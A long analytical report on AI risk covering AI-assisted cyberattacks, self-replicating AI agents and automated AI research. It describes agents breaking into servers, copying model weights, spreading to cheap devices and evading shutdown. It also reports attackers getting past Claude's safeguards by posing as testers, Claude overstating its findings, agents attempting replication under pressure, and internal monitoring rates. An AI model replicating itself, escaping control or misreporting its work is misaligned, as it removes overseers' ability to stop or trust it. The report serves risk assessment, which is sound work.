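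One critic of the SaferAI models proposed a simpler method of describing an AI model to experts in full and asking them to estimate the annual damage. He argued that multiplying separate factors misses how people react. If attacks become very profitable, far more people will attempt them. If losses climb, companies will spend more on defence, governments may step in and attackers will run out of easy targets. An expert who estimates the total can take all this into account, whereas the SaferAI models treat the factors as independent and hold defences constant. He also suspected that agreement on narrow questions can hide disagreement about the overall risk.

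The SaferAI researchers replied that experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about, and that older research on expert judgement supports breaking a problem into parts. When people estimate a total, each may be imagining a different attack without anyone noticing. Estimating factors separately also shows where the risk comes from, which a single number cannot. The researchers accepted that assuming fixed defences is probably the biggest weakness of their models, but they doubted that direct estimates would handle the problem better. They would like to use both methods and compare the results, but say that time and the cost of experts have prevented it.

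Neither side has tested its method against real losses. The separate factors are clearly more useful for deciding which step of an attack to block, but the critic's point about reactions is hard to dismiss when estimating the total loss. In the invented example, if the extra profit doubled the number of criminal groups, the annual loss would be $108 million rather than $54 million, a larger increase than all the gains in skill combined produced.

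### Costs for attackers and defenders

An attack is profitable on average only if the gain from success is greater than the cost of trying divided by the chance of success. Suppose an attack needs 20 hours from an expert who charges $100 an hour, plus $1,000 for servers and a way to receive the money, for a total of $3,000. If it has a 10 percent chance of success, it is worthwhile only against victims who would yield more than $30,000.

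Engadget reports that a median run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy took about 15 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. If an AI run at $168 replaced the expert in the example, labour would become 92 percent cheaper. The smallest worthwhile gain would fall by only about 61 percent, to about $11,700, because the other $1,000 in costs would stay the same. Fixed costs similarly protected the small bakery's workers from automation. The drop would still expose many smaller organisations that were previously not worth a skilled attacker's time.

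Cheaper models let attackers afford more failed attempts. AISI put the price of a full-length run on its ranges at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so their developers cannot monitor their use or withdraw them. Some attackers pay nothing because they use stolen access keys. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* relays a finding by Amazon that thieves ran AI models this way, then used the models to search for more keys to steal.

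Attacks have also become faster. According to the FBI, some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. This makes detection a weaker defence, even though it still works technically. ARTEX generates a lot of suspicious traffic that security staff can detect, but they would stop a three-hour attack only if they could confirm the alert and isolate the machine in, say, two hours rather than four.

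Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses in their own systems. AISI spent two weeks using several leading models to look for errors in a test copy of its research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. GPT-6 Astra also found flaws in products, which Irregular is reporting to the organisations responsible for them. Defenders also have advantages over attackers, such as access to source code and permission to test a system for as long as they like.

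AI makes flaws easier to find for both attackers and defenders, but defenders also have to fix them. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI and critical infrastructure from Australia's CSIRO, points out that operators of power grids or hospitals often depend on old equipment, have to keep it running and get few chances to test changes. Haigh advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, which many such operators could not do. Large software companies may gain more from AI than attackers do, while a small hospital with old systems is probably worse off.

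How long defenders have to prepare depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. AISI found in July that they trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If that lag continued, a model able to solve Zero Energy would be available for anyone to download by about the middle of 2027. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent advances.

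### Recorded attacks

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people choosing the targets and making a few key decisions. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards partly by posing as security testers, which fits Lukošiūtė and Swanda's finding that models rarely refuse neutrally worded requests. Claude also invented some login details and overstated what it had found, so the attackers had to check its work.

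The attacks recorded in 2026 are larger. The FBI links ARTEX to thefts of personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. It also links the tool to a breach involving a backup service, ConnectWise, that made more than 2,250 further customer accounts accessible. According to The Vanguard USA, the security company CrowdStrike claims that one Chinese group used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that both criminals and states use the tool. The Jakarta Post reports separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. The FBI responded with a 90-day campaign to help organisations defend themselves, which Otto (2026) describes in *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting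 attackers’ use of AI tools*.

These cases show that attackers now use AI agents for whole intrusions and on a large scale, which was still an open question when Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote. They do not confirm any estimate of annual losses, because the records give numbers of people, customer accounts and breached organisations, whereas the SaferAI models estimate losses in dollars. There may have been no loss from a customer account that an intruder could have reached. Some of the attacks would also have happened without AI, so even a complete total of ARTEX losses would exceed the harm that AI added.

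The ARTEX cases are also weak evidence about the newest models. The tool is particularly effective against neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services, and its users mostly run cheap models. The damage in 2026 therefore comes largely from abilities well below those used to solve Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates at its Critical threshold for cyber capability, may have added little to these losses. The records of malicious use also don't include harm that AI agents caused during testing, as in the July breach of Hugging Face.

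### What under-reporting does to the comparison

A recorded AI attack has to pass through several filters:

recorded attacks = actual attacks × share detected × share reported × share where investigators identify AI

If victims detect half of all attacks and report 30 percent of those, and investigators identify AI in a fifth of the reports, then only 30 of every 1,000 attacks that used AI are recorded as such. A forecast of 1,000 would look more than 30 times too high even if it were exactly right. If investigators then learned to identify AI in two-fifths of the reports, the recorded number would double to 60 with no increase in attacks. Better identification could explain some of the apparent growth since 2025, because the FBI's alert tells organisations what traces to look for.

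Under-reporting also distorts which models look dangerous. Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign because the attackers used its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer would have seen them. Researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet by early November, and the FBI believes the total is probably much higher because many installations sit behind firewalls. The count may also overstate malicious use, since some of the panels may belong to people testing their own systems.

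The SaferAI models share part of this problem. Their starting values come largely from past data on attacks, so missing reports could make the estimated number of attackers too low. The average loss could be too high if victims mostly report their worst cases. The ratio of losses with AI to losses without it is probably more reliable than either total, if reporting has not changed between the two periods.

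People can also blame AI for losses it didn't cause. In mid-November 2026, Microsoft 365, US air traffic and several large banks suffered disruptions within a few days of the FBI's alert. Stanton (2026) reported in *What is ARTEX?* that officials had linked none of them to ARTEX, AI or any cyberattack, and that some had known technical causes. Counting those outages as AI losses would have greatly inflated the year's total.

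## Self-replicating AI agents: passing component tests and surviving outside them

A self-replicating AI agent would copy itself to computers its developer does not control, which it would pay for or take over, and would keep running when people tried to stop it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this rogue replication and describes the outcome as a self-sustaining population of agents that runs without authorisation. ARTEX differs in that the attackers who run it decide when to start it and can switch it off.

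A self-replicating agent needs a copy of its model's weights, the numbers learned in training that the model needs to run. It also needs computing power, usually graphics processors (GPUs) with enough memory to hold those weights, and money to rent them unless it uses other people's without paying. Finally, it needs persistence, the ability to stay in place when owners, hosting companies or police try to remove it. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, define the threat differently but all list self-replication as a core capability.

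### What the component tests measured

AISI tests these requirements separately with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations. In some tasks the model has to pass financial services' identity checks, and in others it has to buy computing power from a cloud provider. AISI ran the tests in a closed environment and simulated outside services where it could.

On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, nevertheless judged that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The tasks are simpler than their real equivalents, and a real agent would have to complete several in sequence undetected. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at copying themselves onto new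 machines and keeping access to them. AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously.

This appears to be AISI's latest public assessment of self-replication, and it covers only models released up to October 2025. In November 2026 AISI's leaders wrote to the British prime minister about AI risk, but Inc. Russia's account of the letter describes warnings about automated AI research and does not mention replication.

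RepliBench gives better evidence that a model cannot replicate than that it can. AISI reasons that a model unable to do all the tasks probably cannot replicate, but does not claim that a model able to do them all could. The scoring can also make a model look more reliable than it is. The original RepliBench paper reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, counting a task as passed if any of ten tries worked. If the tries are independent, a model can score 50 percent this way with a success rate of only about 7 percent per try.

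### From single steps to the whole chain

Suppose replication takes ten steps and an agent has a 90 percent chance of completing each one, given success at the earlier steps. The chance of completing all ten is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, or 35 percent

An average score hides how much the weakest stages matter. An agent with success rates of 90, 90, 30 and 30 percent on four stages averages 60 percent, but it would complete all four only 7 percent of the time. If its rate were 60 percent on every stage, it would complete all four 13 percent of the time.

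In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at the non-profit Palisade Research tested self-replication from start to finish. They told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model there. The open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude models have no access to theirs, so they copied Qwen's.

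| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took control of the server | Copied the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |

When the chain is divided into nine steps, Qwen3.5-122B's success rates on them average about 85 percent, but it completed the whole chain only 19 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4 took control of the server every time but then usually failed to copy the weights, which fits AISI's finding that 2025 models were weakest at the later stages. That weakness disappeared within nine months, at least in this test.

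The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, so its success rate across all runs was 7 percent. But refusals are a fragile safeguard in an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing.

### What retries and extra copies change

An agent that fails can try again. If each attempt at the whole ten-step chain has a 35 percent chance of success, five independent attempts give an 88 percent chance of at least one success, and ten give about 99 percent. Retrying single steps is more efficient. One retry at each step raises that step's success rate from 90 to 99 percent, and the chance of completing all ten steps from 35 to 90 percent.

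These figures assume that failures are random, but some are permanent, such as when a hosting company requires a document that the agent cannot produce. If half of the failures at each step are permanent, even unlimited retries raise the overall success rate only to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Copies of one model also have the same weaknesses, so a hundred copies may all fail at the same step.

Failed attempts can also alert someone who shuts the agent down for good. If each failure of the whole chain has a one in five chance of doing so, the chance that the agent ever succeeds is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.65 × 0.2), or 73 percent, even with unlimited retries.

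Making one copy is also not the same as sustaining a population. A population can grow only if each copy makes, on average, more than one further copy before someone removes it:

R = attempts per day × chance of success × days before removal

If R is below 1, the population eventually dies out, and starting with more copies only delays this. If R is above 1, starting with more copies makes survival much more likely. In that case, if copies appear and disappear at constant rates, a population started by one agent has a 1/R chance of dying out. With R at 1.5, that chance is 67 percent for one agent and 2 percent for ten that start independently.

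Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes in their tests, and they cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. An agent that made one attempt an hour for 10 days, with a 33 percent success rate, would produce about 80 copies. This assumes that every machine is as vulnerable and powerful as the test server. If only 1 machine in 1,000 were suitable, R, the average number of copies each agent makes, would be 0.08. The number of agents would grow only if at least 1 machine in 80 were suitable, though a smaller share would be enough if agents could reject unsuitable machines quickly.

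The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that Palisade's online simulator projects 13,000 copies within 12 hours for Claude Opus, doubling about every 53 minutes, if the supply of weak targets is unlimited. Palisade presents this technical-tier estimate as an upper limit. In the experiments, agents were told which machine to attack, and every target had suitable hardware and no active defences. Air and colleagues did not test whether agents could find suitable servers on the internet, which they expect would be the main bottleneck.

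### Which limits have weakened since 2024

Air and colleagues credit METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. How large a population of these agents could grow depends on its revenue, its access to computing power and the strength of efforts to shut it down. Some of these limits have weakened more than others.

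Obtaining weights has become much easier. In 2024 the main concern was that a leading model might escape from its developer, which it would have to do unnoticed. An agent can now download a capable open-weight model, and in some of Palisade's runs agents did so without being told to.

The computing power needed for a given level of ability has become cheaper. Qwen3.6-27B runs on one GPU that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, whereas the less successful Qwen3.5-122B needs two faster GPUs that together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in sequence to three rented machines that the researchers had prepared in the United States, Finland and India. This took under three hours, with no human help after the first instruction.

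The evidence on revenue is weaker. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) sets the condition that an agent's expected income must cover its computing, storage and transaction costs. To grow, the agent must also save for the next copy. If it earned $50 a day, spent $36 and needed $200 to set up another copy, it would have to save for about two weeks. Cheaper computing lowers the income an agent needs but also helps its competitors. Anyone can rent the same GPU and run the same model openly, so honest online work would probably earn little more than it cost. Fraud could pay better, but it would give banks and police a reason to look for the agent. An agent also lacks the legal identity needed to open an ordinary bank account, so, according to the paper, it would probably depend on suppliers that accept cryptocurrency.

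Shutdown efforts still seem to work where someone controls the computers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* examined agents inside four AI companies and concluded that they could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments but could not make them highly robust against active attempts to shut them down. This may not hold when the machines are spread across many owners and countries, because nobody has the authority or information to remove every copy.

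Agents are also limited by the length of task they can complete. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that GPT-5 could complete software tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes half the time, whereas self-replication is estimated to require tasks lasting weeks. Air and colleagues cite a doubling time of roughly four months for the length of such software tasks. At that rate, it would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in spring 2027. The weeks-long threshold makes more sense for surviving than for copying, since Palisade's agents copied themselves in an hour or less.

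Meanwhile, companies have given replication a smaller role in their safety policies. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic dropped it in 2026 from the capability thresholds that trigger one of its stricter levels of safeguards, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects release decisions.

### Who would start it

A person could release a self-replicating agent deliberately, and cheap open-weight models make that easier. An agent that started replicating by itself would also need a reason to do so. In a discussion of METR's 2026 report, Robert Wiblin suggests that an agent with a hard problem may seek more computing power, because developers reward models for solving problems by whatever means they can find. This reason does not involve any wish to survive.

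In experiments, whether agents try to replicate depends heavily on the situation. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the tested models attempted to replicate when under operational pressure and given access to a computer cluster. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which copies of Claude with competing goals used such malware against one another. The malware did not contain the model itself, so the experiment is better evidence of what agents will do under pressure than of whether they could sustain themselves. These findings are consistent with AISI's, which concerned spontaneous attempts, but they make the absence of such attempts less reassuring.

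### Infrastructure as a barrier or as a target

Sceptics expect hardware to remain an obstacle. A security specialist quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* says a system as powerful as Claude Mythos needs too many resources to replicate feasibly. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive security, says that sending 100 gigabytes through a company network after every break-in would be very conspicuous. He thinks even moderate monitoring would make Palisade's results look much less alarming.

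The opposing view is that a capable agent can take over hardware it cannot afford. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a research prototype of a computer virus that runs its AI model on the processors of the machines it infects. Such an agent needs no revenue or bank account, but unlike an agent that rents computers, it has to hide from the machines' owners.

Self-replicating agents might get around monitoring by running on household devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report experiments at Anthropic on hardware such as cheap television boxes. A small model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the researchers also ran a larger model across 15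 boxes costing about $55 each, which together produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. At that rate, a task that needed 100,000 tokens would take about three days, which fits Zhou and Freeman's warning that a population of agents on such hardware might take days to double.

In a separate test on eight simulated devices with some security removed, GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, far too many for a television box, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device. No other open-weight model in the test, including those small enough to run on the devices, completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

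Zhou and Freeman project that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, said the work had "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said the scenario was worth studying after a summer in which AI agents had reached external systems, but that nobody yet knows how likely it is.

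Both views can be right, because they concern different models. The largest models will probably stay tied to data centres, where operators can find them and switch them off. But the amount of hardware needed for a given level of ability is falling. In Palisade's test, Qwen3.5-35B never produced a working copy, while its successor of the same size did so in 13 percent of runs. A small model that can copy itself onto today's poorly secured devices would still face later defences, some run by much stronger models. A more informative experiment would give a small model only the hardware it could capture, make it find its own targets, and let defenders try to remove it.

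## Automated AI research: limits set by computing power and human work

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from smaller models, which is one reason self-replication now takes less computing power. AI systems already do part of that research. The fear is that AI will improve AI so quickly that people can't check or correct new systems in time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of people losing control over them.

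Evidence on this subject often combines three quantities without distinguishing them: the tasks AI can do, the share of research work it does, and the change in the pace of progress. The tasks indicate capability, the share indicates how a company uses it, and only the change in pace bears directly on whether oversight can keep up. None of the three is an estimate of harm, because a company could speed up its research and still check the results properly.

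### Which tasks AI can complete

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model should complete in half of its attempts. METR times specialists on most of its more than 100 tasks, which mainly cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's success to human time. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50 percent. It doesn't show how long an agent can work unattended.

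METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeds at about a third, always fails at about a third, and has mixed results on the rest, so the horizon doesn't mean it has an even chance on every task of that length.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. The newest models are too capable for the current tests to measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model completes nearly all of them, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its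 success rate would fall to half.

Even an exact time horizon would be a rough guide to research ability. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while much research has no clear test of success. The people METR times also have little background knowledge of the task, like new contractors, so they probably take longer than experienced employees would. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when scoring is automatic.

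### How much of the work AI does

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that, by Anthropic's own published estimate, Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" is level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, and means that the model can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at or above level 3, at which AI does large parts of a task under close direction. No area of work had reached level 5, full autonomy.

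*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. Staff sampled about 15,000 tasks from the company's work records, messages and documents for July 2026, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. The 26% figure is therefore self-reported, and Claude, the system under study, helped produce it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

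Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also covers oversight. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor, which checks every action before it happens, blocked about 1 in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people see only about 50 of them, so nearly all of this monitoring is already automated. The counts don't show how many dangerous actions the monitors miss. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking such incidents, along with how researchers spend their time, because benchmark scores cannot show whether oversight is keeping pace.

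### Why faster coding speeds up research less

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, of which 80 go on coding and 20 on reviewing the code. AI then makes the coding ten times faster, so it takes 8 hours, but the review still takes 20. The project now takes 28 hours and is about 3.6 times faster. In general, if a share f of the work becomes s times faster,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

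With f at 0.8 and s at 10, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or 3.6. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law. Even if coding took no time, the project would be only five times faster. Making the coding 100 times faster instead of ten would raise the overall speed-up to 4.8, while keeping it at ten and halving the review time would raise it to 5.6. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic.

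By the same rule, if the 26 percent of work that Claude leads took no time and everything else stayed the same, research would be about 1.35 times faster. The true gain could be larger, because AI also speeds up work that it doesn't lead, or smaller, because supervising agents takes time. The 26 percent figure therefore does not measure the pace of research.

In April 2026, Anthropic stated in the system card (a published safety assessment) for Claude Mythos Preview that AI's effect on its overall pace of progress was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling". The gains were mostly in engineering, with less effect on judgement about what to research. This estimate is also self-reported, and Anthropic has not published its method. It came four months before Claude led 26 percent of the work.

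| Quantity | Latest figure | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can complete | Time horizons, unreliable above 16 hours | METR's tests |
| Research work that Claude leads | 26%, August 2026 | Anthropic, using ratings by Claude |
| Merged code that Claude wrote | More than 80%, May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Merged code per contributor | 8 times the 2021–2024 level, second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
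| Researchers' output with AI | 4 times, March 2026 | Estimates by Anthropic staff |
| Overall pace of progress | Well short of doubled, April 2026 | Anthropic, method unpublished |

Outside reviewers have been able to check only part of this. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument didn't account for a large acceleration short of full automation. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. According to METR, much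 of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

### What eight times as much code is worth

The largest numbers in this debate are about code. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into its shared codebase before February 2025. The eightfold rise in code per contributor is harder to interpret because nobody knows how much research the extra code produces.

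Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work this out, in an analysis whose assumptions some of his colleagues reject. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps only with coding, and that

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

Eight times as much code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output per researcher. The estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across most of the range Kwa considers plausible for how well code and other work substitute for each other.

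Kwa rules out the extreme case in which research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. In that case, researchers would spend the time they saved on the other work, and even instant coding could only double the amount of code. Researchers merged eight times as much code, so they must be finding uses for the extra code. Those uses may not be worth much, however, and Kwa's calculation depends on researchers dividing their time in the way that most helps research.

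A 2.8-fold rise in output per researcher does not contradict Anthropic's statement about overall pace, which also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a formula suggested by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of research = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

With computing power unchanged, 2.8 times the labour gives about 1.8 times the pace. A doubling would require about 3.5 times the labour.

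Experimental results give reason to lower these figures. In early 2025, METR randomly chose which tasks experienced open-source programmers could use AI for. The programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had slowed them by about 20 percent on average. They also wrote more lines of code per task with AI, probably 1.2 to 2.6 times as many. If Anthropic's code per task has become 1.8 times as long, near the middle of that range, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold. In a version of Kwa's model where AI speeds up minor code more than important code, output per researcher then only about doubles.

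The trial used models from early 2025, and its result on speed is out of date. METR has since been unable to repeat the experiment because programmers are so unwilling to work without AI, so recent evidence comes mostly from surveys. In one METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold gain reported at Anthropic. Both figures could be right, since the groups do different work with different access to models, but the trial showed that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

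A more direct test is whether agents can improve a research result. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 improvements had already made training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports METR's rough estimate that each further 1 percent speedup took people about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour. METR gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 each, enough to pay for about a 4 percent speedup by people, but the models made only small contributions.

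Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI research agents to a robot that picks the apples within its reach and leaves the higher ones to people. On this view, an agent can produce many improvements quickly when a company first uses it, then contribute little until a better model arrives. Measuring its contribution during that early period would overstate its lasting effect on the pace of research.

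### Computing power, chips and electricity

Computing power is the main constraint at the feasible tier. An AI company needs chips to train its models, to test ideas on smaller ones, and to run the agents that do research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. If agents suggest ten times as many ideas, most will have to wait until chips are available to test them.

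Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity was growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, doubling every seven months. Under Greenblatt's formula, tripling computing power makes research about 1.6 times faster if labour stays the same. By that measure, two years of growth in chips would speed up AI research more than Kwa estimates coding agents have so far.

Agents are also using a larger share of the computing supply. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1 percent or less, since it cannot exceed 100 percent, and it may still be small. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. At that rate, the median researcher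 would spend $150,000 over 250 working days. The chart does not measure how much research this spending produces.

New data centres need electricity, land and political consent. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years. AI companies also rely largely on outside investors, so the growth of computing power depends partly on what those investors expect.

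According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers it unlikely that energy or chips will cause a stall, because the trend shows no sign of flattening. A smooth trend is weak evidence, however, because an electricity shortage might not slow progress until shortly before it became severe. Public data do not support a firm forecast of a stall either. Cunningham and colleagues could find no figures on how much AI companies spend on running models for their own research, so outsiders cannot calculate how many automated researchers a company could afford.

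### When improvement sustains itself

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for anything from AI helping somewhat with AI research to AI doing all of it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask about a more precise concept, "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stop growing. Fully automating research would not guarantee this, because ideas may become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them.

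The model begins with algorithmic efficiency. If a new training method reaches the same ability with half the computing power, efficiency has doubled. Better efficiency makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort improves efficiency again. The acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

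The researchers estimate the return to research by comparing growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate from past models that the response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5. The remaining term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index would have to raise research effort by more than about 15 percent.

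To see how close AI is to this threshold, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that the early model gave no benefit and accept the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff for the newer one, despite thinking it too high. Each point then multiplies research effort by 4^(1/16), a gain of about 9 percent. A gain of 15 percent a point would require the newer model to multiply research effort by about nine. Kwa's estimate of a 1.8-fold increase in overall pace implies a gain of less than 4 percent a point.

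The gap between 9 and 15 percent is less safe than it looks, because the threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. Putting other estimates cited in the paper into the same formula gives the results below.

| Estimated yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort per point needed |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times (the paper's choice) | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
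| 10 times | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the 9 percent figure would already be over the threshold. Some of these estimates cover only the first stage of training, while others cover the whole process. The gain per point has also probably increased. Code per contributor at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 and 8 times by the second quarter of 2026, so an average over 16 points understates what the latest models add. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

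Feedback that is too weak to sustain itself still speeds up research. If the product of the three terms, G, stays constant and below 1, the feedback eventually makes algorithmic progress 1/(1 − G) times as fast as it would be otherwise. A gain of 9 percent per point gives a G of about 0.59 and makes progress about 2.4 times as fast, while a gain of 4 percent makes it about 1.35 times as fast. Progress 2.4 times as fast would never become an explosion, but it could overwhelm a safety team that takes a fixed number of weeks to test each model.

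A company may also find it hard to tell when it has reached the threshold. In the model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), feedback can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid without self-amplifying feedback. If companies share their improvements, the whole industry can cross the threshold even if no single company has, so measurements inside one company could miss the change.

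### Would scarce computing power stop the acceleration?

The case for a fast acceleration depends on faster software progress. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson, who models the pace of AI development, guessed that better software had caused about half of AI progress over the previous five years. He argued that AI able to automate all AI research might make software progress ten times faster. Some kinds of software progress, such as better prompts or tools for agents, need few large experiments, so they depend less on chips. He acknowledged that diminishing returns and other bottlenecks might prevent the acceleration.

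Sceptics argue that ideas are worth little until someone tests them, and that tests need computing power. How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments, for instance by choosing them more carefully. Suppose automation increases research labour 100-fold while computing power stays the same, and labour has Greenblatt's weight of 0.55.

| How well labour can replace computing power | Research effort |
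|---|---|
| Moderately, as in Greenblatt's formula | 12.6 times as much |
| Poorly (half as easily) | 2.2 times as much |
| Not at all | No change |

In the middle case, even unlimited labour would multiply research effort by only 2.2. Economists have not established which row is closest to the truth. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

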